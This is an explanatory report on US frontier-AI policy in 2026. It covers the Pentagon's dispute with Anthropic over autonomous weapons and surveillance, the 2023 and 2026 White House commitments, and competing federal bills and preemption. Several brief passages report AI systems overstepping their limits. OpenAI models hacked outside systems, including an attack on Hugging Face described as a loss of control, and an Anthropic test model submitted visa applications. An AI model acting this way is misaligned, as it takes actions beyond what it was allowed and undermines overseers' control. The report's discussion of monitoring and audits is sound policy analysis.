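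The second label remains in force. In April the appeals court declined to suspend it, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

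The Pentagon withdrew Claude before the outcome was known. It did so more than a month after Hegseth's deadline and did not explain the delay, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon already had a policy on autonomous weapons. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban them, but it requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the department test them rigorously under realistic conditions.

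Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming attacks.

A commander might satisfy the requirement for human judgment by deciding when and where to launch a drone, even if nobody approves the particular target. The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

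Anthropic's worry about reliability overlaps with the directive's testing rules. If Claude can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, a weapon that relies on it should fail the tests. The disagreement was partly about who should judge whether the model was ready. The Pentagon has more experience testing weapons, while Anthropic knows more about how its models fail.

### The terms that other developers accepted

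OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the label. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* says many people suspected that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker, since Hegseth had refused to concede the same points to Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main terms. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". After critics called the surveillance terms vague, the two sides added on 2 March that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data it buys. OpenAI said intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

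Anthropic's limit would rule out using Claude for a drone that picks out an enemy vehicle and destroys it without anyone approving the strike. OpenAI's clause might not, because the directive does not always require a person to approve each target. OpenAI also has technical controls. It runs its models only in the cloud and not on the weapon, controls their safety filters, and has staff with security clearances monitor how the system works. These controls are an advantage over Anthropic's contract, which Anthropic could not enforce technically. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets and send them to a drone over a data link, so preventing this depends largely on the filters and how firmly OpenAI applies them.

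The surveillance clause is stronger than "all lawful purposes" suggests, because it covers purchased data that agencies can often obtain legally. But it bans only intentional surveillance, and Anthropic was also concerned that AI might collect more than its user intended.

OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when the two sides signed it. The published text supports this more clearly for testing, where it cites the 2023 version of the directive, than for human control, where it gives no date.

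Less is public about the other two developers, Google and xAI. According to The Information, Google agreed in April to let its AI be used for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly says the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Axios reported in February that xAI had agreed to all lawful uses of its AI in classified work. By June the Pentagon was testing models from all three companies as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

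### Bills to write the limits into law

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. It would stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It would also keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, a use that Anthropic's two limits did not mention separately. The table compares the bill with the directive and the contracts.

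| | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI's contract | No intentional domestic surveillance, even with purchased data | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Google's contract, as reported | Not intended for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
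| xAI's contract, as reported | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not covered | Allowed after testing and, usually, senior approval |
| Slotkin's bill | No mass surveillance using AI | No killing without human authorisation |

Slotkin's bill matches Anthropic's limits most closely, and she introduced it less than three weeks after Hegseth announced the label. The dispute very probably prompted the bill. Unlike a contract, it would bind the Pentagon no matter which company supplied the model. It would also answer the objection that a private company was making the rules.

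Some of the ideas are older. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The Senate did not pass it.

Congress has taken smaller steps through its annual defence bills. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report regularly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Pentagon can still weaken the directive, but these rules make it harder to do so unnoticed.

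### Whether a supplier may set its own limits

The best case against Anthropic is that elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical technology. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, a commander under attack might have had to wait for a company's permission. An army using several models might also have to track different limits for each one.

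Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company is generally free not to sell something, and that the developer may know best what its model can't do safely. Anthropic stated its limits openly, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The requirement that companies accept all lawful uses also came from a Hegseth memo, not from Congress.

Both arguments are compatible with the Pentagon buying from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. The label is harder to justify, because a company that openly refuses a contract term is very different from one that might secretly sabotage a weapon. The Pentagon could have dealt with the refusal by ending the contract. It also had a reasonable interest in keeping Claude out of contractors' military systems, but that interest did not extend to their unrelated business with Anthropic.

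Anthropic told Lin's court, without contradiction, that restoring the penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The threat of such penalties also reaches companies that have never dealt with Anthropic. The trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A developer with doubts about a military use now has a reason not to write those doubts into its contracts.

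### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal probably had some effect on OpenAI's contract. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms within days, after widespread criticism. The dispute had drawn attention to those terms, and the new wording on purchased data addressed the kind of legal gap that worried Anthropic. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic.

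The refusal did not change Hegseth's requirement that suppliers allow any lawful use. Once the Pentagon had replaced Claude, Anthropic's limits no longer protected anyone from military use of AI. Slotkin's bill had put both limits before Congress, but neither had become federal law by late November 2026. The most concrete legal result so far is the appeals court's ruling, which makes it riskier for a supplier to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

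## Federal policy in the United States: the White House accord and the rival bills

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier AI. Instead, Joe Biden obtained promises from developers in 2023, and Donald Trump did the same in September 2026. Biden turned some of the 2023 promises into legal duties, which Trump abolished in 2025. Trump wants the companies to police themselves, and since December 2025 he has also tried to stop states from regulating them. Anthropic and several members of Congress have drafted stricter federal rules, many of them similar to existing state laws.

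### The promises of July 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more joined in September, among them the chipmaker Nvidia, and Apple joined in 2024. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the companies promised to:

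- test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, using outsiders as well as their own staff;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect the weights of unreleased models;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do, their limits and their safety tests;
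- research the risks that AI poses to society;
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies presented these promises as a stopgap that they intended to keep until regulations on the same issues came into force. The first version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to a company's next model if that model was slightly weaker than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In September the White House extended the promises, for new signatories, to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

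### The executive order of October 2023

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, the law that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. For any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, companies had to report to the government on their training plans, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests.

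The promises to share information with the government and to secure model weights therefore became partly binding. But the order mainly required reports, so a company with weak security could comply by describing it accurately. Most of the other promises stayed voluntary. For example, the order required the Commerce Department to develop guidance on AI-generated content, but private companies did not have to follow it.

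The executive order came three months after the first commitments and covered some of the same subjects, but this is poor evidence that the companies caused it. When the White House announced the commitments, it said it was already preparing an executive order. Officials seem to have wanted certain things from the companies, obtained them first as voluntary commitments and then made some of them compulsory. The companies may still have influenced the details, since they had negotiated the commitments with the White House.

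Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but had not finished it. Wang and colleagues point out that the revocation did not cancel the companies' promises. The order's computing threshold also remained in use, because state legislators had started to include it in their own bills.

### Whether the companies kept their word

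Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these covered the promise to protect model weights: whether a company described its security practices, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

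The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models.

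A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

Some of the high scores are too generous. The average score for identifying AI-generated content was 92%, largely because companies whose models don't produce audio or images passed automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

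The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to the July group's existing business practices. If so, those companies scored well partly because they were already doing what they promised.

Wang and colleagues blame the White House for not creating a way to monitor the promises. They recommend that future commitments be precise, tailored to each company's business, and publicly verifiable, for example through a report six months after signing.

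### What six companies signed in 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

The accord has four main points, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. It originally set no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

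| Subject | What the companies promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | Empower a team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
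| Outside checks | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the four points into laws or regulations, but the companies committed to them regardless (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

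The deadlines fix one weakness of the 2023 commitments, because outsiders will be able to tell fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date. Judging the auditor's work will be harder, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing it. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so one could require a person to watch every dangerous test while another required only an automatic monitor, and both would meet the January deadline.

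Auditors will start work earlier under the accord than under Illinois law, which requires audits from 2028. But Illinois requires companies to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, while the accord's four points only require the auditor to report to the board. Directors might therefore learn of a problem through an audit without the public finding out.

### What "morally binding" means

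The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump told reporters it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who used AI for harm. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

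That law could give the accord more force than Trump's phrase suggests. If a company falsely announced that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the Commission or a state attorney general could accuse it of deception. But a company that hired an auditor and gave it very little to examine would be harder to challenge, because its statement might be literally true.

A company's internal checks can also fail when executives overrule them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). To guard against this, the accord has the internal team and the outside auditor report to independent directors as well as to managers. This could help if the directors have the expertise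 to understand the reports and are willing to delay a release.

This structure resembles ordinary corporate governance more than a safety framework. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, companies listed on American stock exchanges have needed a committee of independent directors to oversee their outside financial auditors. Those auditors, however, work under legal standards and a public regulator, and investors can read their opinions. Auditors of frontier AI have no equivalent standards yet.

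The accord also commits some of its signatories to less than they had already promised. At the Seoul summit in 2024, five of the six said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The accord's four points include no such promise. Four of the six (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) had also signed the safety chapter of the European code, under which officials can dispute a company's decision that a model is safe. Meta refused to sign the code but signed the accord, which leaves such decisions to each company and its board.

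People disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a positive step in many ways that left other questions unanswered. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), the former communications regulator Tom Wheeler objected that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

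Wheeler's objection is hard to answer from the accord's text alone. An auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" does not have to judge whether those controls are sufficient. Illinois's audit has the same limitation, but the state can at least fine a company that breaks its own framework.

### The task force behind the accord

Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic in March. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

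Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems.

Early warnings would be a useful addition, because the accord's four points do not require companies to report incidents to the government. But the warning came with no new penalty. According to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. It agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and how to control models and hold people accountable for them.

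Companies may cooperate anyway, because the government is an important customer and, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, can punish a supplier without an AI safety law. But this pressure is unpredictable. A company can't know how late a notification can be before officials stop tolerating the delay, while the state laws set fixed deadlines.

### Whether the accord displaced a law

On the day of the signing, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked a bill that would have required developers to give the government access to their models 45 days before release. The timing suggests that the accord may have taken the place of a law. Confirming this would require evidence that the bill had a real chance of passing and that the accord's promises reduced that chance.

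There is little evidence of either. Mascellino and Basu do not report that Cruz or the White House cited the accord as a reason to stop the bill, and their accounts of the signing do not mention the bill. Cruz had also favoured lighter regulation since long before the accord. In 2025 he championed the proposed ban on state AI rules that the Senate rejected. He could easily have blocked the bill even if no company had signed anything.

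Trump already opposed new AI legislation, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who called consensus "elusive". Johnson also said that fast technological change had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete.

This also weakens the economic argument that companies pledge in order to prevent a law. In the earlier example, a law was worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it cost 30. If a likely veto reduces the campaign's chance of success to one in four, its expected value is 25, which is less than its cost, so the public would not campaign even if the companies promised nothing. The accord better fits Lyon's alternative account, in which a government falls back on a voluntary agreement because a stronger measure is politically impossible.

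Some signatories also continued to ask for legislation. Anthropic had been promoting its own proposals since June and showed lawmakers a draft bill. In the weeks around the signing, OpenAI called for legal duties on training and security. If these two companies had signed mainly to avoid a federal law, they would have had little reason to keep requesting one. This argument doesn't apply to all six signatories, and a company may ask for a law it prefers to the one Congress would otherwise write.

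An executive order that Trump signed earlier in the year, in June 2026, resembles the blocked bill more closely than the accord does. It lets developers voluntarily give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government has 30 days to review a model but no authority to approve or block its release. None of the accord's four points covers government access.

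Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June. Trump's order allows it to give officials access on 2 May or not at all, while the bill would have required access by 17 April. Opponents of the bill could have argued that the order already gave the government most of what it needed. It is not known whether this influenced Cruz.

The accord may have had a broader effect by giving the administration a response to point to after months of alarming incidents. Basu described it as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to those failures. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. That preference came before the accord, but because the accord's deadlines run into January,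 opponents of a new law now have a reason to ask Congress to wait for the results.

Duball quotes the opposite view from Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Pascal holds that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico first reported Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the main power in the bill would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or AI going beyond human control.

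An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluator, as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* (2026)).

The numbers are the same as those in SB 53, which Anthropic supported in California, and the three sources of danger closely resemble the ones in that law. But SB 53 uses the numbers to define what companies must assess and report, while Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the government may stop a release. No American state has nearly that much power over frontier models. The nearest state provision was New York's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, which Governor Hochul removed.

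Anthropic also used the word "imminent" in its 2024 lobbying, when it accepted that California could act before any harm occurred if a catastrophic risk was imminent. Its position on how much power officials should have has changed more. In 2024 it opposed a state agency with power over safety standards, but two years later it proposed letting the federal government block a release.

The word "imminent" could make this power hard to use. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that its filters miss one request in 50, but nobody knows of anyone planning an attack. The company could argue that the risk is serious but not imminent, because someone would first have to seek out the model's help, get past the filters and succeed in the laboratory. The government could reply that, with millions of users, someone may well try soon after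 release. Unless the bill defined the word, a court might have to choose between these readings while the company waited to launch the model.

The draft would also have done little about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models, so there was no release to block, and the reported damage was far below the draft's thresholds. Regular evaluations of OpenAI might have revealed weaknesses in its test environment, depending on what the evaluators examined.

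### The criticism and Anthropic's defence

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the backlash to the draft put Anthropic on the defensive. Tom's Hardware questioned whether the proposal would be enough to keep a model under control, stressing that it would apply only when at least 50 casualties or $1 billion was at stake. The publication also described Anthropic as lobbying quietly and said the bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

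Anthropic's spokesperson had told Politico that the draft reflected the company's Advanced AI Framework, which it had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June. The spokesperson called its proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". This is a fair reply to the charge of secrecy, at least for the draft's ideas, which Anthropic had already made public, but it doesn't address the concern about the thresholds.

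There is a reasonable case for setting the thresholds high. A power to block a product before anyone is hurt can be abused, and the Pentagon had already penalised Anthropic after the company refused a contract term. Limiting the power to extreme risks would make it harder for officials to use against a company they disliked. High thresholds also leave smaller dangers to other legislation, such as the bills on liability for AI agents.

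The case is weaker if Congress passed nothing else. A model likely to cause $900 million of damage would fall below the limit, and so would one that regularly enabled attacks costing $50 million each, if the law counted each attack separately. Whether the law adds up related harms could matter as much as the dollar limit itself.

Anthropic took the thresholds from an existing law instead of inventing a more lenient test, and they would also apply to its competitors. This makes it less likely that Anthropic chose them to exempt its own products. A company could still prefer high limits because it knows its models will seldom reach them, and nobody outside Anthropic can measure how much that mattered.

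### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Three members of each party sponsored it. Its main provisions become stricter for larger developers (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, though officials could change that number. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports. The largest developers would also have to hire independent, federally licensed verifiers to continually assess their governance, monitoring and protections.

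An under secretary in the Commerce Department would oversee the system and write rules on what a framework must contain at a minimum. These rules could close the main gap in SB 53, which lets a company comply with a weak framework, but only if officials wrote them precisely and had enough expertise to defend them against companies that know their own models better.

The table compares provisions in the two federal texts with earlier laws, bills and company practices.

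| Provision | Federal text | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | FRONTIER Act | Biden's 2023 order, then California's SB 53 |
| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Anthropic's draft | SB 53 |
| Published framework that the developer must follow | FRONTIER Act | Voluntary frameworks from 2023, then SB 53 |
| Regular outside evaluation | Both | Illinois's SB 315 |
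| Licensing or registration of evaluators | Both | A pending New York bill, which would require accreditation from 2029 |
| Government rules on what a framework must contain | FRONTIER Act | California's vetoed SB 1047, with standards from a state agency |
| Power to block a release | Anthropic's draft | New York's removed release ban; the European Commission's power to restrict models |

The FRONTIER Act fairly clearly draws on state law. Trahan's office had described an earlier draft as turning state rules into national standards. According to Restrepo's summary, developers would have to "create, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework, while SB 53 requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. This shared wording is more distinctive than a general interest in safety frameworks.

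Company practice reached the bill through the same laws. Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, California made them compulsory, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationwide. This could happen without any company proposing the clause to Congress. The provisions on licensed verifiers and minimum standards, however, would impose duties that most developers had not accepted in their own frameworks.

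Anthropic's influence on the bill is harder to judge. The company's framework and the bill both combine outside evaluators with a role for the Commerce Department, but these similarities could easily have arisen without either side copying the other. Anthropic began promoting its framework in June, the same month Obernolte and Trahan released their earlier draft and a month before they introduced the bill. Both sides could also draw on the audit that Illinois legislators had approved in May.

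The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by Democrats. Senator Maria Cantwell, who has proposed a framework of her own, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and would be in line to replace Cruz as its chair. This may improve the prospects for new rules in the Senate but would not remove the threat of a veto.

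### The push to override state laws

Preemption means that a higher level of government displaces the laws of a lower one. After the Senate rejected a ban on state AI rules in July 2025, Republican leaders tried and failed to add one to that year's defence bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order to pursue the same aim in other ways.

The order directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws the department considered too burdensome, and allowed the government to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. Finally, it called on Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override those state laws but leave states free to act on some subjects, such as child safety.

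An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and neither can the White House accord, which is only a promise. Congress can, and so can a federal agency if Congress has given it the authority. A court can also strike down a state law that conflicts with federal law or places too great a burden on trade between states.

States kept legislating despite the order. New York finished rewriting the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state rules on frontier AI. Restrepo identifies preemption as the question that has stalled federal AI policy for years.

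### Floors and ceilings

The effect of a federal rule on state law depends on whether it sets a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report a serious incident. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Either kind of rule would speed up reports to California. A floor would leave the 72-hour limits in place, but a ceiling would make New York and Illinois wait up to four days longer.

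Supporters of a ceiling argue that companies release the same model throughout the country, so the strictest state can in effect make policy for everyone. Unlike the states, the federal government also has classified information about foreign hackers and weapons. These are good reasons for national rules on testing and security, but they do not justify removing state laws before Congress has replaced them. Doing so would leave developers with fewer duties while their models become more capable.

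A ceiling would also prolong the effects of past lobbying. If Congress copied the narrow incident definitions that California, New York and Illinois share, and barred states from adopting broader ones, no state could require a developer to report a loss of control like the attack on Hugging Face. A federal law with broader definitions would instead improve the rules in all three states.

### What developers want from preemption

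Most leading developers want national rules, but they have not all asked for preemption on the same terms. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from state AI laws in exchange for working voluntarily with the federal government. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, made a similar offer to California that August. Google also asked the White House in March to support overriding state laws on frontier models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt.

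In 2026 OpenAI supported Illinois's audit law and argued that matching state laws could create a national standard until Congress acts. Its president, Greg Brockman, has meanwhile funded Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants Congress to take the lead. These positions are consistent if the company mainly wants uniform rules, but they don't show how strict it thinks those rules should be.

Anthropic has attached a clearer condition to federal preemption. In June 2025 Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state laws as too blunt and suggested a federal transparency standard that could then supersede state rules. Under that approach, companies would get uniform rules only after Congress had created a federal duty, whereas a voluntary partnership could have been enough under OpenAI's 2025 proposal.
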